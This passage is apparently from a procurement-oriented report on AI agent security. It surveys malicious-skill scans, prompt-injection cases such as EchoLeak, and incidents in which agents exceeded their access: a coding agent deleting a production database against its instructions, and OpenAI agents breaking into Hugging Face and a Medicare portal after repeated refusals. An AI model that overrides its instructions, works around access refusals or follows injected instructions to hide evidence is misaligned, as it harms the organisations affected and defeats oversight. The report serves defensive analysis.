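| Holzbauer and colleagues | Varies by scanner | Flagged by a marketplace's scanner | 3.8% to 41.9% | 18 repositories with flagged skills, all judged benign |

The 26.1% includes deliberate attacks, careless code and practices that merely could lead to harm, such as not fixing the version of an outside program. Liu, Wang and colleagues say that their method cannot reliably separate these. Only 5.2% of skills had a flaw serious enough to strongly suggest malice. In the hand-labelled sample, 86.7% of the skills their scanner flagged really had a problem (its precision), and it found 82.5% of the skills with problems (its recall). These figures allow a rough correction:

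true rate ≈ flagged rate × precision / recall = 26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825 ≈ 27.4%

This is within their own range of 23–30%. They also had to leave out skills whose repositories had been deleted, which may have included some of the worst.

Holzbauer and colleagues found that scanners rarely agree. Of 27,111 skills that five scanners had all examined, at least one scanner flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33. They then used a language model to compare a sample of skills that two scanners had both flagged with the software projects they came from. Only 15 of 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That figure applies only to this flagged sample, although the paper's abstract could be read as applying it to all skills. The sample also excluded ClawHub, where Koi had found its campaign, and an attacker could get past the comparison by writing a convincing project around a malicious skill.

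False alarms are common partly because malicious skills are rare. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the best detector in use at a public hub missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of benign ones. If *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *r* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of benign skills it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

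With *p* at 0.16%, only about 0.8% of alarms would be real. With *p* at 11.9%, as on ClawHub in early February, the share would be 42%. This calculation assumes that the detector performs as well on a real registry as it did on the test collection, much of which researchers wrote themselves.

Many false alarms concern sensitive operations that a skill legitimately needs, such as reading a password to log in to a service. Yang and colleagues found that one detector on ClawHub warned against installing 45.8% of the skills it had examined. An agency that followed every warning would reject nearly half of those skills, and staff who learned to ignore the warnings would also ignore the correct ones.

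Scanners that raise fewer false alarms tend to miss more malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. One scanner caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 benign ones. VirusTotal, a widely used malware-checking service, flagged only four benign skills but caught just 21.6% of the malicious ones. However, it caught 87.9% of the 703 malicious skills that came from real registries. Buyers comparing scanners therefore need to know whether a test used real or constructed attacks.

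Passing a registry's own scan is also weak evidence of safety. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that said they performed security checks.

### MCP servers

Researchers have scanned MCP servers since 2025, but few scans give a reliable flaw rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite an early study that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers and poisoned tool descriptions in 5.5%, but they do not give its sample size or false-positive rate. *Exposed by Design* (2026) lists earlier scans of 1,899 open-source repositories and 67,057 registry entries. Both used static analysis, which examines code or descriptions without running anything. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) also uses static analysis, with CodeQL, a program that searches code for known types of mistake.

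Static analysis can cover thousands of servers with little effort but cannot show how their owners have set them up. A server with sound code may still answer requests from anyone if its owner never required a password. *Exposed by Design* instead tests running servers that anyone can reach over the internet, looking for ten categories of vulnerability. A clean result may not last, because a server's owner can change what a tool does after users have approved it, an attack known as a rug pull.

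Other researchers start from flaws already reported. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) began with 119 records from CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, and confirmed that 24 concerned the Model Context Protocol. Most of the 24 were critical or high in severity. The common types let an attacker run commands on the server or reach files outside the server's intended folder. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) combined CVE records with reports from 100 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers.

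These totals show what kinds of flaws occur but not how common they are, because servers that nobody has examined have no reported flaws. A server with several repaired flaws could be safer than one with none reported, so a buyer learns more from how quickly the maintainer fixed flaws than from how many were reported.

### Squatting and abandoned names

An attacker can also exploit how people and agents choose components. Koi counted 29 malicious skills with names based on "ClawHub", many of them misspellings meant to catch people who mistyped it. In tool squatting, an attacker registers a tool under a deceptive name or description so that an agent uses it instead of the genuine one. *MCPGuard* (2025) credits Narajala and colleagues with a remedy, a tool registry that administrators control.

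Agent squatting applies the same trick to a whole agent. An attacker lists an agent under a false identity, and other agents send it work and data. The scans above do not measure how common this is. The attack requires agents that find each other through a directory or a similar service, so the casework agent, with its four fixed tools, is not exposed to it, but a larger system might be. According to Staufer and colleagues, six of the 30 products in their index supported Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, and all six were enterprise platforms.

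Some marketplaces link to skills on GitHub instead of hosting copies. If the owner of a GitHub account renames it, an attacker may be able to register the old name and publish different content at the address the marketplace links to. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that depended on seven repositories open to this attack. Half of the skills had been downloaded 25 times or fewer, but one had 2,032 downloads. A scan before the takeover would find nothing wrong, so an integrator should keep a copy of the version it checked and install only from that copy.

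### What developers publish about finished agents

A buyer of a finished product can seldom scan its components, so they have to rely more on what the developer discloses. The 2025 AI Agent Index has 45 fields of information for each of its 30 products, as of 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). Information was missing much more often in the eight fields per product that cover safety, evaluation and social impact.

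| Type of product | Products | Empty safety fields |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat agents | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

Enterprise agents automate business tasks and are the closest to what a benefits agency would buy, but their developers publish the least about safety. Across all types, 25 of the 30 products had no published results from internal safety tests. Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 products, and found such testing documented only for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex.

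Most developers document compliance with general security and data protection standards, and only five products had none on record. But an audit of a company's security controls does not show whether its agent would follow hostile instructions in a letter. An entry may also give little detail. For example, HubSpot names the firm that carried out a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) on Breeze but does not publish the method or results.

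An empty field does not prove that a developer has done no testing. The index uses "None found" where its researchers found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that something was absent. A developer might share its results only with customers, or might have published them after the cut-off date or in a language other than English or Mandarin. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% replied at all, and they commented substantively on just four of the 30 products.

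The agency should ask the vendor about each empty field before comparing bids. If the vendor has results but considers them confidential, the agency can ask to see them under a non-disclosure agreement. If the vendor has none, the agency must arrange its own test or accept the uncertainty. The agency should also ask the vendor for the evidence behind the filled fields, since the index's researchers did not test the products.

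### Private components, real harm and government suppliers

Public scans leave out much of what a government supplier might use. The January scan did not cover private repositories, official collections or skills that companies distribute internally. The index excludes agents built for a single field, such as the casework agent. The agency would need an AI bill of materials from the supplier to find out whether it wrote all its own tools or copied an open-source MCP server into its product years ago.

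Scans also provide little evidence of how many people a malicious component has harmed. A skill does nothing until someone installs it, and download counts can include researchers and automated programs. Most scans weight every skill equally, although one popular malicious skill could do more damage than hundreds that nobody uses. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a scan of 6,309 listings from July and August 2026, excluded both the most popular skills and the unused ones. One publisher accounted for 266 of the listings, so that publisher's habits could noticeably shift the overall rate.

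None of these scans drew its sample from government suppliers. Such suppliers may be safer than the open market if they use few outside components and review each one. But they may also rely on custom connectors to old case systems, which no outside researcher has examined. The agency can learn more by having someone scan the components of the product it intends to buy. If the product has a dozen components, the agency should expect about two false alarms at the rate Yang and colleagues measured, few enough for a person to investigate each one.

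## Case reports of real incidents

When a scan finds a dangerous component on the market, only an incident report can show that it caused harm. The most useful reports trace the whole incident, including the entry point, the flaw, the access used, the damage, the discovery and the repair.

The incidents fall into three kinds. In the first, an attacker exploits an agent or the company that supplies it. In the second, an agent makes a mistake without being attacked, using access it should never have had. In the third, several organisations learned in 2026 that an AI developer's agents had entered their systems. These kinds need different remedies. For example, a filter against hostile text does not stop an agent from making its own mistakes.

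### Attacks on agents and their suppliers

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business correspondence but contains hidden instructions for Copilot, a technique called indirect prompt injection. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents. Following the hidden instructions, it puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

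Copilot acted as a confused deputy by using the employee's file access to serve an outsider. The researchers bypassed all three of Microsoft's safeguards: a filter for injected instructions, the removal of outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites for loading images. None of these changed the underlying design, which put strangers' text and confidential files in the same prompt and let the answer trigger a request to an outside server. The flaw therefore arose in design, and an attacker could exploit it in operation.

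Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public learned of it. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. These scores describe how much harm a flaw could do, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

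ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration described in the same paper, used an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send data from a connected Gmail account to the attacker's site. The request to that site came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in the records of the user's browser or employer. An agency that suspected such a leak would need logs from its supplier.

Other attackers target the supplier. Amazon Q Developer is a programming assistant that runs inside a code editor. According to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the system that built the assistant had a GitHub token with broader rights than it needed. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the assistant's public repository, and the release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. Customers received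 the code, but a syntax error prevented it from running. AWS replaced the token, removed the code, released a clean version and told customers to stop using the tampered one.

This flaw arose in development and reached customers during operation, through an update, so testing the previous version would not have protected them. Checking that the update came from AWS would not have helped either, because AWS's own process had published it. Waiting a few days before installing routine updates would give a supplier time to find such code, but it would also delay fixes for known flaws.

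A later bulletin, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), describes a different weakness in software behind the same assistant. If an attacker tricked a programmer into opening and trusting a malicious project, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically, without the attacker having to manipulate the model.

The theft of access tokens from Drift did far more damage. Drift is a chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft that companies put on their websites. It connects to services such as Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. For each connection, Drift can hold an OAuth token, a key that lets one service act in another without a password.

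Mandiant, the incident-response firm that Salesloft hired, found that an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code from several repositories (Salesloft, *Trust Center*). The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August until at least 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

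Nothing in these accounts suggests that the attacker manipulated a language model. The tokens gave direct access to the customers' records, just as the service account's key would give access to the benefits agency's case files. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that most customers probably saw Drift as just another approved app, although connecting it extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud. Many had also stored passwords and keys in their Salesforce records, so one stolen token could give access to several other systems.

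The flaw on Salesloft's side was in how it protected its code and keys. Customers added to the risk at deployment by giving Drift access to their records. The attacker exploited both while Drift was in operation. The investigators dated the first suspicious activity to 22 March, 139 days before the first known use of the Drift tokens on 8 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after that first known use.

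Salesloft initially indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. But on 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Customers who relied on Salesloft's initial statement would have left some of those tokens active for longer. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September, replaced the keys and stopped using personal access tokens for its GitHub account.

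If the vendor hosted the casework agent, the key to the benefits agency's case system could be stored in the vendor's cloud in the same way. The agency could set the case system to accept that key only from the vendor's network addresses. Salesloft told customers that all genuine Drift traffic should come from a known list of addresses, so such a rule would have blocked stolen tokens used from any other address.

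### An agent with too much access

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a programming agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS in nine seconds. PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential did not match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It searched for a token to do so and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it allowed every action in the account, and Railway's programming interface (API) deleted the volume at once.

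The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database.

The agent's standing instructions forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane calls this a confession, but a model asked for an explanation produces a plausible one, so the answer is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. The agent's violation of its instructions is much better evidence for Crane's conclusion that rules in a prompt are only advice and that enforcement has to come from the token and the API.

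Railway's account differs from Crane's on some points. Crane wrote that nobody could limit what a Railway token could do. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed but that the steps for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Crane believed the backups were gone because Railway stored them in the same volume. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable. Both had interests to defend, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway sells hosting to people who build with agents. But they agree that the token was far too powerful for its purpose.

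The excessive permission arose at deployment and caused harm in operation. A design decision at Railway made the harm worse. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's website, but deletions through the API, which the agent used, were immediate. By 1 May, Railway had extended the 48-hour period to API deletions (Railway, 2026).

The benefits agency could have the same gap without noticing. Its case system might ask a caseworker to confirm a change of address on screen, or keep the old address for a few days, while the address tool's connection does neither. Someone has to test the safeguards through the agent's connection.

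### Agents inside other organisations' systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reconstructed the incident and counted roughly 17,600 actions over several days, according to Gleb Tsipursky's FedScoop commentary, *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*. The agents stole credentials and found a new route whenever defenders closed one. The only customer content they reached was five datasets connected with cyber evaluations, and Hugging Face found no wider effect on the models and datasets it offers to customers.

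Tsipursky blames familiar weaknesses, such as excessive privileges and long-lived credentials, which the agents could exploit at machine speed. If each of 17,600 actions had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of opening a route, there would be about an 83% chance that at least one did. This is only an illustration, because real actions build on one another, but it shows how many attempts can make it likely that agents find a weakness a human intruder would probably miss.

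An earlier intrusion, which became public only in September, involved a government system. An internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards of the public models was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it tried a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A flaw in the portal let it read non-public files without an account. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released in November. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) covers the public announcement.

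| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline |
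| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | The government makes it public |

OpenAI reported that the agent had read aggregate health statistics, internal file names and parts of program files, and had created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Ministers called the impact relatively minor. The portal was an old system. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to the government's better-protected open-data site.

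Services Australia would have been a target even if it had never bought an agent. Listing the threats to an agent during procurement would not have protected it, because the flaw was in its own website. Agencies also need a separate inventory of their public systems, especially old ones that seem unlikely targets. An agent researching medical statistics has good reason to visit a statistics portal that may hold little interest for a human criminal.

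Detection was also weak, and Services Australia did not learn of the intrusion for 84 days. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might never have been discovered without the company's email. An agency can reduce such delays by checking its logs for repeated attempts to get around a refusal, and by making sure that warnings sent to a public inbox quickly reach someone who can act on them.

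The incident suggests that buyers should ask what an agent does when a system refuses it access, which prompt injection tests don't cover. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent in the incident before it found a way around. The casework agent has no browser or command line, so it could not get into another organisation's systems unless an update gave it new tools. Inside the case system, however, it might respond to a refusal by looking for the same information elsewhere. For example, if the agency had blocked the file of a claimant in hiding, the agent could search a relative's file for the claimant's address.

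A buyer also needs to know how soon the supplier will report an incident. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion at least 29 days before it sent the email. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts, but had since learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent had broken no current law, but the government has accepted a recommendation to require such reports within a fixed time. Until such a rule applies, an affected agency depends on its own monitoring and on the developer's willingness to tell it.

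### Where the flaws arose

| Case | Where the flaw arose | Where it was exploited or did harm | Access used | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Design: strangers' emails and internal files in one prompt | Operation: an incoming email | The employee's right to read files | Research demonstration; no known victims |
| Amazon Q | Development: an overly broad token in the build system | Operation: an update | Permission to change the assistant's code | Malicious code delivered, but it could not run |
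| Drift | Development: weak protection of code and keys; deployment: customers' tokens kept by the supplier | Operation: use of the stolen tokens | Customers' own connections | Data stolen; over 700 organisations potentially affected |
| PocketOS | Deployment: an account-wide token in a file | Operation: the agent's mistake | Every permission in the hosting account | Live database deleted, later recovered |
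| Hugging Face | Development: weak confinement of agents under test; also weaknesses at the target | Development: during a test | Stolen credentials | Five datasets reached |
| Medicare portal | Development: an internal agent without the usual safeguards; also a flaw in the target's website | Development: an internal run | None; the flaw required no account | Non-public files read |

In the four cases involving a product in use, the flaw arose before operation but could do harm only in operation. This supports asking about the earlier stages before a purchase. How well customers could have protected themselves varied widely. PocketOS could have kept the token off the programmer's machine, and Drift's customers could have kept passwords out of their Salesforce records. Copilot's customers could do little about its design except restrict what it could read. Amazon's customers could not have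 repaired its build system, but they could have asked who could change the product and whether a person checked each release.

The life cycle is less useful for analyzing the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions, because each involved two systems with separate histories and the targets controlled no stage of the agent's life cycle. None of the six cases involved poisoned training data or a backdoored model, but six cases are too few to infer much about how often such attacks happen.

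### Model attacks and ordinary faults

The known losses came mostly from ordinary faults in credentials and permissions. The Drift attacker stole keys, and the PocketOS agent found a key that granted too much access. Even the malicious ClawHub skills mostly relied on a conventional password-stealing program. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, the two cases that depended on prompt injection, were demonstrations without known victims. Researchers, however, have concentrated on attacking prompts, memory and tools, which were the main targets in the experiments that Baek and colleagues examined.

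The experiments are still relevant, since successful injections may be missing from the public record because nobody noticed them. A stolen token can leave traces that investigators know how to find, such as a connection from an unfamiliar network address, but an agent that follows a hostile email makes a normal-looking request from its usual account. In EchoLeak, the hidden text included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email.

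Attackers also choose the easiest method. As long as credentials stolen from one supplier can open hundreds of companies' records, few criminals need to work out how to mislead a particular model. If organisations secure their credentials, prompt injection may become more attractive. The experiments, unlike incident reports, show how well it would then work.

The models also made some of the ordinary faults worse. The token at PocketOS did no harm while it sat in a file. A human programmer with a mismatched credential would probably have asked a colleague before using an unrelated key to delete something. An agent looking for a way to finish its task can use a forgotten permission and cause a loss within seconds.

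The cases give an agency with limited time good reason to deal with keys and permissions first. Narrow permissions would have limited the damage at PocketOS, and they limit what an attacker can reach through a successful prompt injection. A better filter on incoming text would not have helped PocketOS or Drift's customers.

### Gaps in the record

Companies decide much of what the public learns about their incidents. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account. Salesloft's later summary mentions the use of personal access tokens but not how the attacker obtained them. AWS's bulletin on the tampered extension gives the cause and the fix, but not what the code was meant to do or how many people installed it. Some disclosures follow press reports. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*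 (2026) reports that, after Reuters wrote that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site, the company confirmed that they had used wiki sites as message boards.

Early accounts can also be incomplete or wrong. Crane published his post about 30 hours after the deletion, before Railway recovered the data, so anyone who read only that post would think the loss was permanent. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* dates the deletion to May instead of April. In Australia, a minister first described the agent's visits to three other public bodies' websites as entirely normal. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government sites.

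Researchers' demonstrations can be mistaken for attacks that caused harm. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in their title, and write that the flaw allowed data theft from a product in use. They also write that the private report and early repair prevented harm. Both statements are accurate, but counting EchoLeak as a theft would be wrong because it had no victim.

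Lists of incidents may also mix agents with simpler uses of AI. The AI Incident Database includes a case from March 2025 in which a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority exposed housing programme applicants' personal data through ChatGPT. The case is relevant to any agency that employs contractors, but a person disclosed the data by using a chatbot, so it is not evidence about the risk of giving an agent access to case files.

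Nobody can turn these reports into an incident rate without a count of the agents in use. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and its review covered billions of evaluation and training runs. Dividing the first number by the second would mislead a buyer, because the review was still going on at the time of the hearing, one run could affect several organisations, and agents in a developer's tests may have different safeguards and tasks from those in an office. The benefits agency would learn more about its own risk by recording how many actions its agent takes and how often a caseworker has to reverse one.

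## What government guidance and purchasing rules ask of buyers

Incident reports can show a buyer which risks to worry about, but a supplier only has to do what the contract or the law requires. Security agencies publish advice, which buyers may ignore. Budget and purchasing authorities issue rules that bind the agencies doing the buying, and they write contract clauses that bind the supplier once the contract is signed. Several of these documents refer to the stages of an agent's life cycle, but they seldom use them to set out what a supplier has to prove.

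### Risks by kind, remedies by stage

The most detailed official advice on agents discussed here is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its partners in the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance. It sorts the risks into five kinds:

- privilege risks, where an agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals or imitates its identity
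- design and configuration risks, such as a system that checks permissions only when it starts up
- behaviour risks, where an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended or misleads its operators
- structural risks, which spread through the connections between agents, tools and outside components
- accountability risks, where nobody can work out afterwards what caused an action

The recommendations follow a different order: design, development, deployment and operation. No table connects the two. A reader worried about accountability has to collect the advice on logging from the development part, on legal responsibility from the deployment part and on audits from the operation part.

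In the guidance's procurement agent scenario, an attacker exploits the agent through a minor tool. The organisation had given the agent broad access "to reduce friction" and reviewed its permissions only at initial deployment, and other agents had come to rely on its output. The guidance presents this as an example of privilege risk but spreads the relevant recommendations over all four stages. The table below matches them to the scenario, which the guidance leaves to the reader.

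| Weakness in the scenario | Recommendation that addresses it | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| One agent can use finance, email and contract systems | Limit each agent to the minimum access its approved tasks need | Design |
| An attacker can get in through a minor outside tool | Allow only approved tools, in versions that someone regularly checks | Development |
| The agent receives all its access at once | Start with limited access and widen it in phases | Deployment |
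| Nobody reviews the permissions again | Verify identity and authorisation at every request | Operation |
| The agent can approve payments alone | Require a person's approval for high-impact actions | Operation |

Although the scenario concerns an agent that handles purchases, it is also a warning for organisations that buy agents. An organisation could get good answers from the vendor about the first two weaknesses and then create the third and fourth itself after signing.

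### Advice for someone choosing an agent

The design and development parts of the guidance give instructions to builders, but the agencies suggest that buyers use both when sourcing agents. A buyer has to turn the instructions into questions. For example, the design part recommends mechanisms that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself. A buyer could ask which software enforces this limit, and ask to see it refuse a request. The development part recommends a way to return to an earlier, known-good version. A buyer would want to know how long that takes, and whether it also restores the records that the faulty version changed.

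The agencies recommend red teaming (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) and sandbox trials, but they set no pass mark and do not specify which results a vendor should show its customers. They warn that reliable validation can be "nearly impossible" because many existing evaluation methods are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. The adaptive attacks that defeated 12 published defences support this warning. A buyer can still learn something from a vendor's tests, but a good score does not guarantee that an agent is secure.

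In their advice on outside components, the agencies tell readers to consult two publications on software bills of materials from CISA, the American cyber security agency, "when procuring agentic AI systems". A software bill of materials lists a program's components, with details such as their suppliers and versions. For the casework agent, it would name the scanning software in the letter reader. If someone later reported a flaw in one version of that software, the benefits agency could check within minutes whether it was affected.

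But such a list covers software, and would not normally describe the examples on which the vendor fine-tuned the model or the recorded sessions from which the model learned to use tools. In experiments, a few hundred poisoned examples of either kind were enough to plant a backdoor. An AI bill of materials also lists models, data and services. The guidance's further reading includes a paper on this by a G7 working group, but the recommendation itself covers only software and just refers the buyer to documents about such lists. A buyer who wants to receive a list, and a new one with every update, has to require this in the contract.

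Under government guidance, organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They should also consider other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping a process that has little value.

The casework agent fails this test because it can open every case file and change any address without approval. The benefits agency could remove both powers and use the agent only to draft answers to general questions about benefits. That version would be much safer but would save caseworkers less time.

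The agencies do not define "low-risk", but they recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. This is a reasonable start, though an action that looks reversible can have effects that are not. For example, a caseworker can correct a wrong address in a minute, but a violent former partner may already have read a letter sent there.

The guidance's rules for approving high-impact actions are also in some tension with its advice to keep to low-risk tasks, since the rules would be unnecessary if everyone followed that advice. Its conclusion seems to reconcile the two by advising organisations to start with clearly defined low-risk tasks and deploy agents incrementally, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. On this reading, an agency could eventually let the agent handle addresses,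 but shouldn't sign a contract that assumes it will do so from the start.

Some of the advice applies to the buyer's own systems. An appendix lists ordinary security measures that should be in place before the buyer deploys any agent, such as replacing long-lived passwords and keys with ones that expire when a job is done. An agency can check these before it issues a tender. If its old case system can't issue short-lived keys, no bidder can supply an agent that uses them there.

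### The American memoranda

In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how federal agencies buy and use technology. According to Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025), a 2023 executive order directed OMB to issue guidance on government procurement and use of AI. In April 2025, OMB replaced the resulting guidance with two memoranda, M-25-21 on the use of AI and M-25-22 on its purchase. Both bind federal agencies and cover AI in general, with no separate rules for AI agents.

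M-25-21 has stricter requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it. An agency without access to the model or code must test in another way, such as by querying the service and observing the output. This suits buyers of finished agents, who can seldom examine the model file.

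It is debatable whether the casework agent counts as high-impact. It doesn't decide claims, but a claimant whose letters go to the wrong address may miss a deadline and lose a benefit. An agency that classified the product as a drafting aid would avoid the mandatory test, even though the address tool needs testing more than any other part.

M-25-22 follows the steps of a purchase, from identifying the requirement to closing out the contract. It encourages agencies to test proposed products before choosing one, and it restricts suppliers from using non-public agency data to train commercial models without consent. It also aims to prevent lock-in, where an agency cannot leave a supplier without losing its data or working methods. In late October 2026, Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) cited the memorandum as the policy behind the exit terms in a new federal contract clause.

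M-25-22 and the Five Eyes guidance therefore complement each other, but nothing connects them. M-25-22 covers what an official should do at each step of a purchase, and the Five Eyes guidance covers what an engineer should do at each stage of the agent's life. An official who used only M-25-22 could run a careful competition and still let the integrator decide the scope of the agent's service account.

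### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for the federal government and runs contracts that other agencies can use. In 2026 it wrote a standard clause for AI purchases, which went through two drafts.

GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that suppliers objected to its breadth, including its ban on AI components from non-US entities. In June, GSA (2026) published a narrower draft about data in large language models and asked for comments. It issued the final clause on 28 September, effective 19 October.

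The clause is a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its regular purchasing regulation for a whole class of contracts. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), the memorandum that governs these deviations, instructs GSA's purchasing staff to follow the new text instead of the old regulation. A deviation applies to new solicitations from its effective date, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. It remains in force until GSA rescinds it or, after a public comment period, makes it part of the regulation. The clause therefore binds only suppliers whose GSA contracts contain it, not everyone who sells agents to government.

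The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists agentic systems among the products the clause covers. The clause applies only when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The casework agent meets both conditions, since it reads claimants' letters and drafts replies. A chatbot that the integrator uses to write its own invoices normally falls outside the clause.

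### Who has to comply at each stage

The June draft of the clause defined four types of supplier, such as developers and integrators, each with its own obligations. The final version instead uses the four stages, which are NIST's categories of AI work: design, development, deployment, and operation and monitoring. According to Mondaq, the main contractor must pass the clause's obligations on to any subcontractor who does such work and handles government data.

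The stages and a condition about data therefore help determine who has to comply. The data condition matters for attacks during development. If a vendor downloads a published model and runs it on its own servers, the organisation that trained the model never sees a claimant's letter. The clause would not apply to that organisation, even though someone could have installed a backdoor there.

Suppliers had asked for a rule of this kind. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes Nvidia's Bruce Andrews, who wrote that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This principle is fair for confidentiality, because a company that never receives the data cannot leak it, but poor for the model's integrity, which depends on its authors and training data. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use its best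 efforts to vet subcontractors, but vetting a firm that handles the agency's data is different from investigating how someone else trained a model.

The clause does include some requirements about a model's origin. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors must maximise the use of systems developed and operated in the United States, and must disclose whether anyone modified a model at a foreign government's request. According to Will, contractors need not pass requirements about foreign control down to fully open models, whose code and training data anyone can inspect, but this exception does not cover models released only as weights. The distinction also makes sense for security, since a buyer with only the weights cannot check the training data for poisoning. But a model's country of origin reveals little about whether a contractor or data supplier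 slipped in harmful examples.

### Attestations, records and tests

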